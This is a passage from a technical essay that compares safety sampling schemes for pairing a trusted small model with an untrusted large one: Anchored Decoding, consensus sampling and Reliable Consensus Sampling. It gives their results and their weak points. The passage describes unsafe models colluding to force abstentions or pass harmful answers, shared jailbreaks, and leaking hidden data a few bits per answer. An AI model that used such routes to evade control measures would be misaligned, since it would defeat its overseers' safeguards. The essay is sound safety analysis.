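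*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the setup with L and T. Its small model has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained only on openly licensed text, and its large model is the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. At each token, the method chooses the distribution P closest to the large model's, subject to a limit on D(P‖T), where T is the small model. The solution is a geometric pool whose weights depend on the limit. In the running example, a limit of 0.28 gives equal weights, and a limit of 1.26 or more makes P equal to L. Any unused part of the limit carries over to later tokens, and the total across all tokens limits how far the whole text can diverge from the small model.

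At settings that removed at least 75% of the measured copying gap between the two models, 53% of the claims in the generated biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the small model alone. Generation was about 1.1 times slower than with the large model alone. So a small model can curb a fault in a much larger one without reducing accuracy to the small model's level, at least when the fault is verbatim copying.

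The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. The smallest allowance that He and colleagues tried was 0.1 per token over 200 tokens, a total of 20. With natural logarithms, this lets the pool produce with certainty any text that has at least a one in 500 million chance under the small model. A memorised page is far less likely than that, but a short harmful answer may be likely enough to qualify.

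### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often to be useful. It also points out that unsafe models can collude to make the program reject more harmless answers by giving those answers very low probability. The safety theorem holds whatever the unsafe models do, but collusion can leave little except abstentions and bad answers.

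The proposed replacement, Reliable Consensus Sampling, never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it shortlists up to s rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. It then returns the one for which the k − s largest model probabilities have the highest sum. The researchers simulated groups of safe and unsafe models, using output distributions based on three Qwen models. Their "safe rate" is the share of requests answered by a safe model, so it counts abstentions as failures. Separating the abstentions gives these percentages:

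| Unsafe models | Original: safe source, unsafe source, abstained | Reliable: safe source, unsafe source |
|---|---|---|
| A minority | 20.4, 7.8, 71.8 | 82.9, 17.1 |
| Half | 15.8, 11.7, 72.5 | 81.5, 18.5 |
| Colluding | 1.5, 15.6, 83.0 | 67.9, 32.1 |

The new method answers far more requests, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models. But it passes on about twice as many answers from unsafe models when unsafe models are a minority or collude. If one bad answer is much worse than an abstention, the original method may be preferable. The test recorded only which model each answer came from, and an unsafe model can give a harmless answer, so the figures don't measure harm.

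The new method's risk bound has an extra term, (1 − Z)^R times the chance that the answer chosen after R failures is harmful. The proof treats this term as negligible for large R, which is reasonable only if the overlap is not tiny. In the running example, with an overlap of 0.42 and R = 3, the method works well, always answering and giving B a probability of 0.05. In Cohen's example, only the memorised text has any support from both models, so the method returns that text whenever it draws it at least once, which happens seven times in eight at R = 3. The method's theory requires a majority of the models to be safe, which a developer who has only L and T lacks because one of the two is unsafe.

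### Objections

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't make any model safe. Applying it requires a reason to believe that s of the k models are already safe, and when the models are L and T, the only basis for that belief is trust in T.

The assumption is weaker when models share flaws. Kalai and colleagues expect the algorithm to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in training) than against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, while one jailbreak often works on many models. If a prompt makes both L and T give the same harmful answer 40% of the time, the minimum rule gives that answer a probability of at least 40%.

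The guarantee also covers only one request at a time. Kalai and colleagues prove that each answer can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits from the unsafe models, because the algorithm behaves as if it drew R answers from the safe models and let the unsafe models affect only which one it returns, if any. At R = 3 the limit is two bits, so leaking the 67-bit card number from the image test would take at least 34 answers. Cohen similarly proves that under near access-freeness, a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct the entire training set.

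Long texts are the greatest practical obstacle to consensus sampling. The smaller of two probabilities is never above their geometric average. If the geometric averages add up to 0.98 at each token, the overlap is therefore at most 0.018 after 200 tokens and at most about two in a billion after 1,000, so consensus sampling would almost always abstain. The overlap may shrink more slowly in practice, because models with different habits, such as in punctuation, may still agree on how to continue a text that already follows one of those habits.

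Short answers in a fixed form, such as yes/no answers or chemical formulas, give the models fewer ways to differ. Kalai and colleagues also suggest multiplying the acceptance probability by a constant and capping the result at one. This makes abstention rarer but raises the limit on harm by the same factor.

Another of their suggestions suits L and T better. L could write a short hint and T could write the full answer, so that T might produce a proof it would never have found alone. The limit on harm would then depend on T's behavior after reading the hint, which could be worse than its behavior without one.
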